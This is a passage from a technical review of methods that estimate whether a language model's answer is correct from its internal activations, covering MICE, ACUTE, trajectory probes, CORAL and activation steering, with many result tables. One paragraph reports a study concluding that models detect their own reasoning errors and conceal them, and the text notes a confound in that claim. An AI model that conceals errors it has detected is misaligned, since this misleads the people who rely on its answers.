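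Next, the developer labels each output right or wrong. This is easy for multiple-choice answers, which have a key, and fairly easy for tool calls, which a program can compare with a reference call. A summary has no single correct version, so its label has to come from a cutoff on some similarity score. The estimator learns to predict whatever the labels measure, including any errors in the labels.

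The activations are too large to use whole. A model with 50 layers and 4,000 numbers per layer produces 200,000 numbers for every token. A classifier trained on all of them for only 1,000 answers will easily learn patterns that separate right answers from wrong ones only by chance, and it will then fail on new answers. The developer therefore reduces the activations to between about thirty and several thousand features per answer. The methods below differ mainly in how they do this.

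The classifier can be a logistic regression, which is the weighted sum shown earlier, or a random forest, which averages the estimates of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree is built from a different random sample of the training answers. It splits its sample into small groups, called leaves, using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether one feature exceeds 0.3. A new answer goes through the same questions to reach a leaf, and the tree uses the share of correct training answers in that leaf as its estimate of the probability that the new answer is correct.

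Researchers disagree about which classifier works better. In early experiments for *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani and colleagues found that random forests slightly outperformed logistic regression. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes consistently outperformed non-linear ones. The two studies use different features, and neither suggests that the classifier matters much more than the features.

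Finally, the developer recalibrates the classifier's output on held-out answers and applies the decision threshold from the previous section.

### Recalibration

Recalibration means learning a function that turns a classifier's raw score into a probability. The function should be fitted on answers the classifier wasn't trained on. According to *Probability calibration*, a guide for the Python library scikit-learn, a classifier performs better on its training answers than on new ones, so a function fitted on the training answers would produce probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

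Four methods recur in this research.

- Histogram regression sorts the scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of right answers in its bin. The "recalibrated" estimator in the previous section's tables did this with four groups.
- Kernel regression replaces the bins with a weighted average. The new confidence for a score c is Σ K(c − cᵢ)·yᵢ / Σ K(c − cᵢ), where cᵢ and yᵢ are the score and outcome of each held-out answer, and K is a bell-shaped weight that shrinks with distance. Smooth ECE uses the same smoothing.
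- Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + exp(A·f + B)), where f is the classifier's raw score. It has only two numbers to learn, A and B.
- Isotonic regression fits the step function that has the smallest squared error and never decreases. Suppose 13 of 20 held-out answers with a score of 0.5 are right, but only 17 of 30 with a score of 0.7. The shares, 0.65 and 0.57, run the wrong way, so isotonic regression merges the two groups and gives all 50 answers 0.60.

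According to the scikit-learn documentation, isotonic regression performs as well as or better than Platt scaling with more than about 1,000 examples, but it overfits small samples. Platt scaling preserves the order of the scores, and therefore the AUROC, while isotonic regression can create ties.

All four methods take one number and return another, so they cannot distinguish between two answers that start with the same score. This makes them a useful baseline. If a developer recalibrates token probabilities and an activation-based estimator still does better, the activations must contain information that those probabilities lack.

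It's less clear whether a random forest needs recalibration. A single deep tree tends to give extreme probabilities, because each leaf holds only a few training answers. Averaging the trees makes scores near 0 and 1 rare, since a forest can output 0 only if every tree does. *Random Forest Calibration* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2025) found that a well-tuned forest was at least as well calibrated as forests corrected by the leading recalibration methods.

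Tuning strongly affects how good a tree's probabilities are. In one small example, a tree with one split has an expected Brier score of 0.38, summed over both outcomes. A tree with no splits gives every case the same probability and scores 0.50. A tree that keeps splitting until every leaf is pure gives only probabilities of 0 and 1 and scores 0.75. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) reports a forest that needed correcting. Its ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.045 with Platt scaling and to 0.034 with isotonic regression.

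### MICE: comparing drafts from each layer

The model-internal confidence estimators (MICE) in *MICE for CATs* build on a technique called the logit lens. A language model determines its next token by multiplying the last layer's activation by a large table of weights, the unembedding matrix. Every earlier layer's activation has the same size, so a researcher can multiply it by the same matrix to see which token the model would have chosen had it stopped at that layer.

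Subramani and colleagues let the model write its tool call as usual, then take the highest-scoring token at each position in the call from each earlier layer. This gives one draft of the call per layer, with as many tokens as the final version. In Llama 3 8B, drafts from the first two-thirds of the layers look random. Drafts from later layers contain words related to the request and get steadily closer to the final call, though they still change considerably in the last few layers.

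They hypothesized that how a model reaches an answer carries information about the answer's quality. According to *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026), an answer that the model refines slowly through its layers should deserve more trust than one that appears suddenly at the end. This could hold even if both answers have the same token probabilities.

MICE uses BERTScore to measure how close each draft is to the final call. BERTScore uses a separate language model, DeBERTa, to turn the tokens of both texts into vectors, then matches the tokens and measures their similarity. A model with 32 layers yields 31 scores. MICE adds one more feature, the product of the call's token probabilities, and feeds all 32 numbers to a logistic regression or a random forest of 1,000 trees.

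The researchers tested MICE on three instruction-tuned Llama models, using a synthetic dataset covering 50 tools. They trained it on 1,500 requests, tested it on 750, and counted a tool call as correct only if it exactly matched the reference. The next table gives tool-calling utility averaged over all thresholds. The base-rate column is calculated from the models' accuracies of about 42%, 32% and 31%, which are inferred from the published scores.

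| Model | Base rate | Best recalibrated token probability | MICE with random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.104 | 0.118 | 0.144 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.054 | 0.057 | 0.095 |

Recalibrated token probabilities barely improved on the base rate. Both they and MICE were well calibrated, with an smECE of 0.05 or less for the token probabilities and 0.03 to 0.04 for MICE. MICE did better than the baselines at medium and high risk. When a wrong call loses as much as a right one earns, MICE earned 0.07 to 0.10 credits per call, compared with at most 0.033 for the baselines. When a wrong call loses 9 credits, MICE earned about 0.02, because very few calls were safe enough to make. Token probabilities without recalibration lost between 0.32 and 1.53 credits per call at that penalty.

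The gain depends partly on the classifier. The token-probability feature was the most important in both versions, and in the random forest it was about three times as important as any other. For Llama 3 8B, a logistic regression on that feature alone (equivalent to Platt scaling) scored 0.120, and adding all 31 similarity scores raised this only to 0.125. The random forest made much better use of the similarity scores. For Llama 3 8B, it scored 0.143 with the second half of the layers and 0.127 with the first half, which fits the idea that late changes matter most. But the fitted weights show no clear pattern across individual layers, so they don't directly confirm the hypothesis about slow refinement.

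MICE also needs training examples of the tools it will be used with. When the researchers held out one tool at a time during training, MICE's performance on the unseen tools fell to the level of the recalibrated baselines.

The method's main practical drawback is speed. For each query, a program must multiply every layer's activations by the unembedding matrix and then run DeBERTa on every layer's draft. In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani and colleagues estimate that this makes each query 40 to 50 times slower if the language model is about the size of DeBERTa. Few developers would accept such a delay for a confidence score, though the ratio should be lower for a larger model because DeBERTa's running time stays the same.

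### ACUTE's features

ACUTE (activation-based confidence, utility and trust estimation) uses the activations directly, without the drafts. It first averages the activations over all the tokens of the answer, which gives one vector per layer. It then computes three kinds of features from these vectors.

The simplest input to an estimator is the averaged activation vector at a single layer, which contains a few thousand numbers. Subramani and colleagues train one estimator per layer and report the best one in each of the early, middle and late thirds of the model.

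Another version replaces each layer's vector with one number, its cosine similarity to the last layer's vector. For vectors a and b this is a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A model with 32 layers gives 31 numbers. This version approximates MICE by measuring how close each layer is to the last one, and it takes less computation because it needs no decoding and no second model.

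The third version uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. ACUTE finds these directions separately for every layer and records where each answer lies along the top 10 or 20. With 20 directions, a 36-layer model gives 720 numbers per answer. This keeps far more information from each layer than a single similarity does.

All three versions pass their features to a random forest of 500 trees with a maximum depth of ten. The product of the token probabilities is also an input, but leaving it out changes AUC-EURO by at most 0.002 in the PCA versions. It was the most important feature in MICE, so the activations seem to contain most of the information it provides.

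### ACUTE's results on three tasks

Subramani and colleagues tested ACUTE on three tasks using six open-weight models: Gemma 3 (4B and 12B), Qwen3 (4B and 14B), Phi-4 and SmolLM3-3B.

- MMLU consists of four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The researchers trained on 50 to 200 questions per subject.
- APIGen asks a model to fulfil a request by calling tools from a list. They trained on 1,000 requests and tested on another 1,000.
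- SciTLDR asks for a one-sentence summary of a scientific paper, given its title and abstract. They trained on 1,992 papers and tested on 618.

The next table shows AUC-EURO, where higher is better, with smECE in brackets. The figures are averages over the six models.

| Estimator | MMLU | APIGen | SciTLDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.72 (0.17) | 0.53 (0.22) | 0.66 (0.15) |
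| The same, histogram regression | 0.77 (0.11) | 0.78 (0.02) | 0.77 (0.08) |
| The same, kernel regression | 0.79 (0.07) | 0.78 (0.02) | 0.77 (0.08) |
| ACUTE, early layer | 0.79 (0.07) | 0.86 (0.05) | 0.78 (0.08) |
| ACUTE, late layer | 0.83 (0.07) | 0.87 (0.07) | 0.77 (0.08) |
| ACUTE, cosine similarities | 0.81 (0.09) | 0.83 (0.03) | 0.77 (0.08) |
| ACUTE, 20 components per layer | 0.81 (0.08) | 0.88 (0.06) | 0.78 (0.09) |

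On MMLU, the best version of ACUTE scored 0.83 and the best baseline scored 0.79. Most of the difference came from high-risk decisions. For thresholds above two-thirds, a version using a late layer scored 0.80, against 0.74 for kernel regression. For thresholds below one-third, the gap was only 0.91 to 0.90, because trusting nearly every answer is close to the best policy there.

The single-layer scores may be slightly too high. Each task had only a training set and an evaluation set, and the researchers report whichever layer did best, so the evaluation answers may have influenced the choice of layer. The PCA versions use every layer, so they avoid this problem.

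The largest gain was on APIGen, 0.88 against 0.78 for the recalibrated baselines. The base-rate estimator scores 0.777 on this task, so those baselines barely improved on predicting a constant. Adding Platt scaling and isotonic regression didn't help. Averaged over seven models, no recalibration of token probabilities scored above 0.79.

The raw product of token probabilities scored only 0.53, much worse than a constant, because it shrinks as an answer gets longer. A call of 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.97, has a product of 0.40. Recalibration can correct the general underconfidence, but it can't restore a ranking of answers that length and formatting have distorted. In the MICE study the researchers left formatting tokens out of the product because those tokens added noise, but for ACUTE they found them hard to isolate and kept them all. They also made no comparison with stated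 confidence, P(True) or agreement among samples. The APIGen result is good evidence that activations contain a strong signal about tool calls, but weaker evidence that a developer needs activations to get one.

On summarisation, ACUTE shows almost no gain over the recalibrated baselines. Its best versions scored 0.78 and the baselines 0.77, even though the baselines gave nearly every summary the same confidence. The difference was statistically significant for six of the seven models eventually tested, but too small to change many decisions. For thresholds above two-thirds, every method scored 0.92, probably because none of them accepted any summaries.

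The labels may explain why ACUTE scored close to the best baseline on summarization. A summary counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures how much of its wording appears in the same order in a reference summary, was at least 0.3. A good summary that uses different words is therefore marked wrong, and the model's activations can't reveal which words the reference uses. Changing the cutoff to 0.2, which about 60% of summaries pass, or to 0.4, which about 6% pass, didn't help. ACUTE stayed within 0.03 of the best baseline at both cutoffs for every model.

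The summaries also show how calibration can fail on new data. At a cutoff of 0.2, every recalibrated estimator had an smECE between about 0.15 and 0.20, which suggests that the share of passing summaries differed between the training and evaluation sets. An estimator learns the base rate of correct answers in its training set, so its confidence will be off if that rate changes.

Subramani and colleagues' results suggest that correcting the random forest's output is worthwhile, although they cite Shaker and Hüllermeier as their reason for leaving it uncorrected. When they set aside a fifth of the training data for Platt scaling, the 20-component version's smECE on APIGen fell from 0.054 to 0.029, and its AUC-EURO rose from 0.873 to 0.878.

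The researchers also tested a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates only part of its 30 billion parameters for each token. On APIGen, ACUTE scored 0.872 and the best baseline scored 0.820. This gain of about 0.05 was the smallest among the seven models tested, although the researchers suggest that larger models of this kind may benefit more from ACUTE.

### Noise, sample size, layers and running cost

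A random forest with hundreds of inputs might outperform a one-number baseline simply because it has more inputs. To test this, the researchers mixed the 20-component features with random noise matching each feature's mean and variance, in both the training and test data.

| Share of noise | AUC-EURO | smECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.873 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.867 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.850 | 0.06 |
| 75% | 0.814 | 0.05 |
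| 100% | 0.778 | 0.05 |
| Base-rate estimator | 0.777 | 0.001 |

With pure noise in place of the activations, ACUTE scored the same as the base-rate estimator, so its advantage on APIGen comes from the content of the activations. The smECE barely changed as noise replaced that content, which is a practical example of the weakness described in the previous section.

ACUTE needs few labelled answers on this task. The researchers drew 20 random training sets of each size, from 25 to 1,000 APIGen requests, and trained estimators for Gemma 3 12B. With only 25 examples, the versions that use activations or principal components beat both baselines trained on all 1,000, though those baselines were weak, scoring about 0.76 on this model. MICE had needed more data. Kernel regression did better than MICE with 150 examples or fewer, and the MICE random forest needed about 300 examples to overtake kernel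 regression trained on the full set.

On MMLU, all six models showed a similar pattern across layers. The first layer, whose activations contain little information beyond the identity of the current token, gave very poor estimates. Performance was then roughly flat over the first 40% of the layers, rose steadily between 40% and 65%, and stayed flat after that. A developer who wants to use a single layer can therefore choose almost any from the last third.

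The pattern was weaker on APIGen, where an early layer already scored 0.86. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so early layers contain little information about whether it is correct until later layers have processed the question. A tool call is longer, and features such as its length or the tool it names may by themselves indicate how likely it is to be wrong. If so, part of ACUTE's success on APIGen comes from recognising difficult kinds of calls.

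Estimating correctness from activations adds negligible running time. Qwen3-30B-A3B took an average of 15.75 seconds to write an APIGen answer on two graphics processors, and the random forest took 0.00007 seconds to score it. The model computes the activations anyway, so a program only has to save and average them.

### Trajectories through the layers

ACUTE's cosine version and MICE both describe how a model approaches its final state, but neither uses the individual steps. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) builds its features from those steps.

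The MLP in each layer of a language model adds a vector to the residual stream and seems to play a large part in recalling facts. These vectors, placed end to end, form a path with one step per layer. Eusebi and colleagues record this path at the final token of a multiple-choice question, just before the model answers, and calculate eleven numbers at each layer, two of which are always equal. Some measure the size of a step compared with the average step. Others measure whether a step continues in the direction of the previous one, whether it points towards the end of the path, or whether it reverses what earlier layers have built up.

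One of the features, coherence, is the straight-line distance from the start of the path to the current point, divided by the length of the path so far. Two steps of lengths 3 and 4 in the same direction have a coherence of 1. If they are at right angles, the path is 7 units long and ends 5 units from the start, so the coherence is 0.71. If they are in opposite directions, the path ends 1 unit from the start, and the coherence is 0.14.

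These features are the inputs to a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, so a reader can see which features and layers it uses. Each feature also appears a second time, multiplied by the token probability of the chosen option, so the regression can treat a sharp turn as stronger evidence of an error when the model is confident.

The researchers tested nine models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, on five datasets of 10,000 four-option questions each. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is lower when wrong answers get lower confidence than correct ones. The trajectory probe did better than the chosen option's token probability in 41 of the 45 model-dataset combinations.

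The improvement was largest where token probabilities ranked answers poorly. For Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, the area fell from 0.505 to 0.287. For Qwen2.5 14B, whose token probabilities already ranked its answers well, it fell only from 0.111 to 0.109.

Eusebi and colleagues also trained a neural network on the full activations from every layer, to see how much information the trajectory summary loses. The trajectory probe did at least as well in 10 of the 45 cases and came within 0.02 in another 20. It was clearly worse on a dataset of questions about summaries. For DeepSeek 7B, for example, its area was 0.293, compared with 0.148 for the full activations and 0.436 for token probabilities. On that dataset, the path's shape misses much of the information in the activations. The large gain over token probabilities also suggests that ACUTE didn't fail because the subject was summarisation, since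 here each question had a definite right option.

Trajectories do offer some insight into how errors arise. On the summary questions, Qwen2.5 14B was more likely to be wrong when its last quarter of layers made unusually large changes that went against what earlier layers had built up. This fits the idea behind MICE. On CosmosQA, a reading comprehension dataset, the signs of error were fainter and spread over more layers. The clearest was a sideways drift around the middle of the model. A late reversal is therefore a warning sign only on some tasks.

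### Requirements and costs

All three methods need labelled answers from the kind of task the estimator will be used on. Twenty-five labels may be enough for a first version, but a developer needs hundreds more to recalibrate and check it, especially at thresholds such as 0.95, where mistakes should be rare. Labelling is easy when a program can check the answers. For open-ended work such as summaries, the developer must either pay people to judge the answers or accept an automatic score that may measure the wrong thing.

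These estimators also need access to activations, which outside users of most commercial models don't have. Subramani and colleagues point out that a model's developer always has this access and has a commercial reason to make its products more trustworthy. A developer could run an estimator internally and show users only the confidence. Users would then have to trust that the confidence is accurate, or test it themselves against answers they can check.

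Finally, each estimator is specific to the model and task it was trained on. Two models represent the same text with different vectors, so an estimator trained on one does not work on the other, and a developer who retrains a model should expect to refit its estimators. Transferring an estimator between tasks is also unreliable. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes transferred between similar tasks but failed on different kinds. When Eusebi and colleagues left one dataset out of training, their probe improved on token probabilities in only some cases.

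## What the internal signal tracks, and whether it can correct answers

An estimator can distinguish right answers from wrong ones without any information about the answers themselves. Every model usually gets some questions right and almost always gets others wrong, so a probe that only detects which questions the model tends to get wrong will still score well.

Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model is right 90% of the time on the easy ones and 10% of the time on the hard ones. An estimator that assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.1 to every answer to a hard one is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.90. But if the model answers the same question ten times, all ten answers get the same confidence, so the AUROC among them is 0.5.

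Someone deciding whether to trust an answer can still use this estimator, because that decision requires only the probability that the answer is right. Replacing wrong answers with right ones requires a signal that correctly ranks different answers to the same question, which this estimator doesn't provide.

### Predicting success from the question alone

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly before the model writes anything. For six open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each question, then marked the model's answer right or wrong.

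Their probe averages the activations for questions the model got right, averages those for questions it got wrong, and uses the difference between the two averages, w, as a direction. The score of a new question is

score = (h − μ) · w / |w|

where h is its activation and μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score is not a probability, so the researchers report AUROC but not calibration.

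The probe was trained on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and compared with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier that used only the wording of the question. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Classifier on wording | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
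| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA the classifier did slightly better than the probe for five of the six models, so the wording of a trivia question predicts success about as well as the activations do. The probe generalized much better to new subjects, with the highest AUROC in 22 of the 24 comparisons on birth years, cities, sums and medals. It also worked well with as few as 160 training questions.

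The most extreme scores suggest that the direction measures something like familiarity. Among Mistral 7B's correct birth years, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. A. A. Milne also scored high, although the model gave his birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. The probe could not detect that mistake because its score was computed before the model answered. Questions to which models replied "I don't know" scored at the low end.

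The probe did little or no better than chance on GSM8K, a set of word problems that require several steps of arithmetic (AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60). The same probe predicted success on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so numbers alone were not the obstacle. A probe trained on GSM8K did reasonably well, which suggests that the activations hold some information about whether the model will solve a word problem, but in a different direction from the one for trivia.

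*Physics of Language Models* (2024) supports this with synthetic school math problems, where probing revealed some mistakes before the model had written the first step of its solution. Most errors began when the model's internal state wrongly marked a quantity as needed or as ready to calculate. These are planning errors, whereas wrong trivia answers usually come from a missing fact, so there is no obvious reason for one activation direction to indicate both.

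### Right answers or answerable questions

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, read the activation later, after the model had finished its chain of thought (its written reasoning) and just before it gave its answer. They studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They trained a logistic probe on about 10,000 TriviaQA answers, then tested it on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, with ten answers to each question. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

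| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe | Probe AUROC, all answers | Probe AUROC, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.948 | 0.743 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.913 | 0.700 |
| NQ-open | 0.440 | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.826 | 0.587 |
| SimpleQA | 0.066 | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.704 | 0.561 |

The probe was well calibrated on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about named people, places and works. Accuracy fell from 73% on TriviaQA to 27% on EntityQuestions, and the probe's confidence fell with it, although the probe had no labelled answers from the new dataset. Its ECE was 0.014, compared with 0.529 for stated confidence. Even after stated confidence was recalibrated on TriviaQA with isotonic regression, its ECE averaged 0.274 over the three new datasets.

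The figure of 0.014 is partly due to luck. Forty versions of the probe, with different layers and settings, did almost equally well on TriviaQA, but the worst of them had an ECE of 0.079 on EntityQuestions, which is still far lower than that of stated confidence.

The probe's low ECE is less impressive on SimpleQA. Its Brier score was 0.076, worse than the 0.062 that the base-rate estimator would have scored. The probe beat the model's stated confidence (0.532) mainly because it gave nearly all answers low confidence, as almost any sensible estimator would when the model gets 93% of the questions wrong.

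The last column covers only questions to which the model gave both right and wrong answers, and shows how often the probe ranked a right answer above a wrong one. Pooled over the four datasets, this AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. Counting how often each answer recurred among the ten samples did about as well, with AUROCs of 0.637 and 0.669 respectively. The probe contains some information about the particular answer, but most of its high overall AUROC comes from distinguishing questions the model can answer from those it can't.

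Xi and colleagues tested whether probe scores could help correct answers by sampling 32 answers to each question and choosing the one with the highest score. They compared this method with majority voting, which takes the most common answer, and with an oracle that succeeds whenever any of the 32 answers is right.

| Dataset (Qwen3-14B) | Highest probe score | Majority vote | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
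| TriviaQA | 0.778 | 0.771 | 0.879 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.315 | 0.306 | 0.447 |
| NQ-open | 0.458 | 0.492 | 0.695 |
| SimpleQA | 0.074 | 0.077 | 0.246 |

The probe and the vote are almost equally accurate, and both fall well short of the oracle. For Ministral-3-8B, the probe was less accurate than the vote on three datasets, by at most about one point, and 0.1 points more accurate on the fourth. Using a different layer would not have helped much. On TriviaQA, accuracy stayed between 0.748 and 0.778 whichever of Qwen's 40 layers the probe used.

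The probe, like sampling, has trouble telling a firmly held misconception from knowledge, because the two look much alike in the activations as well as in the output. Xi and colleagues shuffled the order of the options in multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong option every time. The probe's average confidence in these answers was 0.67.

### The dispute over hidden knowledge

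Researchers disagree about how much more a model's activations reveal about facts than its answers do. According to Tran's *Not One Belief* (2026), an influential paper by Orgad and colleagues, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), found that a model may encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one. Orgad and colleagues located the signal mainly in the answer's tokens.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's knowledge of a question using pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Knowledge is the share of pairs in which a score ranks the correct answer higher. The paper compares a probe with scores based on the model's output, across three models and four types of fact. The probe measured more knowledge in all 12 combinations, by an average of 57% for a Gemma model but only 14% for a Llama model. The best output-based score throughout was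 P(True), the probability the model gives that an answer is true when asked, and it accounts for the small gap in the Llama model.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) were more sceptical in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* According to Xi and colleagues, the paper found that internal states are only a weak guide to which of a model's own samples is correct.

These findings are compatible because Gekhman and colleagues compare a probe with the model's output, and a probe can rank answers better than the output without ranking them well when that output ranks them poorly. Xi and colleagues' data show the same thing. Among answers to the same question, the probe had an AUROC of 0.650, compared with 0.596 for Qwen3-14B's stated confidence, but this was not enough for the probe to beat a vote. Models seem to have hidden knowledge in the sense that their activations rank answers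 somewhat better than their output does. There is much less support for the stronger claim that a probe can usually find the right answer when the model gives a wrong one.

### CORAL's correction of multiple-choice answers

Miao and colleagues' method, CORAL, appears to contradict this. It raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 61% to 75% on RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions from school exams.

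CORAL works on questions with a fixed list of options. The researchers run the model once for each option, with the option placed after the question. Each run gives them a probability p for the option and an activation averaged over the option's tokens. They then train a probe to predict the residual

r = y − p

where y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The residual is positive when the model gives the correct option too little probability, and negative when it gives a wrong option too much. The squared residuals of a question's options add up to its Brier score, so a probe that predicted every residual exactly could reduce that score to zero.

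The probe is a neural network with four hidden layers. The training penalises large weights and large predictions, which discourages the network from memorising its examples. To correct the probabilities, CORAL computes

p′ⱼ = max(pⱼ + γ(r̂ⱼ − r̄), 0) / S

for each option j. Here r̂ⱼ is the predicted residual, r̄ is the average prediction over the options, and γ sets the strength of the correction (1 worked best). S is the sum of the numerators, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

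For example, if a model gives options A to D probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and B is correct, the true residuals are −0.50, 0.70, −0.15 and −0.05. Suppose the probe predicts −0.10, 0.20, 0.02 and 0, which average 0.03. Subtracting that average from each prediction and adding the results to the original probabilities gives 0.37, 0.47, 0.14 and 0.02. The probe underestimated the errors, but B now has the highest probability instead of A.

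Miao and colleagues call CORAL a steering method, though steering usually means changing a model's activations as it runs. CORAL changes only the probabilities assigned to a supplied list of answer options, so it doesn't affect any text the model writes and can't correct a free-form answer.

### Why CORAL's gains vary

CORAL and the selection test by Xi and colleagues both use a probe to choose among several answers. Differences in training may partly explain why their results differ. CORAL's probe was trained on every option of each question, so recognising a hard question doesn't help it predict which option is right. The correction then subtracts the average prediction, which removes anything the probe adds equally to all the options. Xi and colleagues trained on about one answer per question, so their probe never had to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, and question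 difficulty was probably the easiest pattern to learn.

CORAL may also have started from a poor way of choosing answers. Miao and colleagues followed the templates of EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used evaluation toolkit. Its standard templates for MMLU and CommonsenseQA list the options by letter and compare the probabilities of the letters. For the other benchmarks in the next table, they compare the probabilities of the options' full wording, without listing the alternatives. The probability of an option's full wording partly reflects its length and phrasing, so a model can favour a wrong option just because its wording is more natural.

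The table shows CORAL's gain in accuracy over ordinary few-shot prompting, averaged over three 7-billion-parameter chat models from the Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

| Benchmark | What the standard template scores | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| RACE | Wording | 14.5 |
| OpenBookQA | Wording | 14.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Wording | 10.5 |
| HellaSwag | Wording | 3.5 |
| MMLU | Letters | 2.4 |
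| Math-MC | Wording | 1.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | Letters | 0.9 |

The evidence favours the weak baseline as the main explanation. All three large gains are on benchmarks scored by wording. The two benchmarks scored by letter, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, show small gains, even though CORAL's probes were trained on questions from both. CORAL used a separate probe for MMLU, trained on 8,400 MMLU questions, and half of the other probe's training questions came from CommonsenseQA. If training on every option were enough to find right answers, these two benchmarks should have been among the most improved.

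The models' scores before correction also suggest that scoring answers by wording understates what the models can do. Qwen2.5-7B got 73% on MMLU, which includes professional law and medicine, but only 50% on OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science.

A probe doesn't always gain much over scoring answers by the probability of their wording. In HellaSwag, the task is to pick the most likely continuation of a passage, so the probability of the text is already a sensible score. Math-MC needs calculation, and a probe can't easily supply a result that the model hasn't calculated. The gain also depends on the wrong options, which were written by test writers in CORAL's benchmarks, while Xi and colleagues' probe had to reject errors that the model itself had treated as plausible.

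No experiment has directly tested these explanations against each other. Someone could do so by applying CORAL to RACE with lettered options, or by training Xi and colleagues' probe on right and wrong answers to the same questions.

CORAL could improve calibration even where accuracy hardly changed. Mistral-7B's ECE on MMLU fell from 0.185 to 0.033, while its accuracy rose by only three points. On RACE, where its accuracy rose most, its ECE went from 0.032 to 0.031.

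### Looking for the signal in single features

Miao and colleagues also tried to find individual parts of the model that carry the signal. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that express an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, so a researcher can remove a feature and see what changes.

Removing 300 features that seemed related to correctness, one at a time, changed ECE by an average of 0.0001. Strengthening the 128 most helpful features together lowered accuracy by 0.12 percentage points and slightly worsened calibration.

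Attention heads, which move information between tokens, showed a similar pattern. DeepSeek-7B-Chat has 960 of them, and a probe on the best single head explained only 8.5% of the variance in the residuals. It took 526 heads to account for 80% of the total signal. Information about correctness therefore seems to be spread thinly across the model, which may be why a probe that combines thousands of numbers can use it when single features can't.

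These ablations changed the activations, unlike CORAL's own correction. They provided no evidence that adjusting a few features could improve answers, but they didn't test the probe's direction as a whole.

### Acting on the signal

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tested the whole direction in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained a linear probe to detect errors from the activation at the end of each of 100 written solutions to competition mathematics problems, and evaluated it on 200 other problems. AUROC was 0.96 for Qwen2.5-3B and between 0.72 and 0.85 for four other models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

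For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the activation after the first step of a solution predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used only the words of that step. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its errors and conceals them. But the activation also depends on the problem, which the text classifier's input did not include, so the probe may partly have been recognising hard problems.

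They checked for this by having models solve each problem five times. On problems with mixed results, wrong solutions got higher error scores on average than right ones. The difference for Qwen2.5-3B was 0.55 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores follow a bell curve. Xi and colleagues found almost the same value for factual questions.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve the models' reasoning. For steering, they changed each activation as the model wrote:

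h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's error direction, scaled to length 1. Setting α to 1 removes the part of the activation that lies along this direction, and a value above 1 reverses it. They also used the probe to choose among 12 solutions, and asked models to revise their work. Finally, they tried patching, which puts an activation from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. The starting accuracies in the table differ because the tests used different sets of problems.

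| Change | Qwen2.5-3B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering → steering at the best strength | 0.53 → 0.56 | 0.60 → 0.64 |
| Majority vote among 12 → highest-rated by probe | 0.75 → 0.62 | 0.75 → 0.70 |
| No revision → revising every solution | 0.60 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.67 |
| No revision → revising only wrong solutions | 0.60 → 0.61 | 0.70 → 0.71 |
| No patching → an equal blend with a correct solution's activation | 0.65 → 0.00 | 0.33 → 0.07 |
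| No patching → subtracting the error direction | 0.65 → 0.65 | 0.33 → 0.47 |

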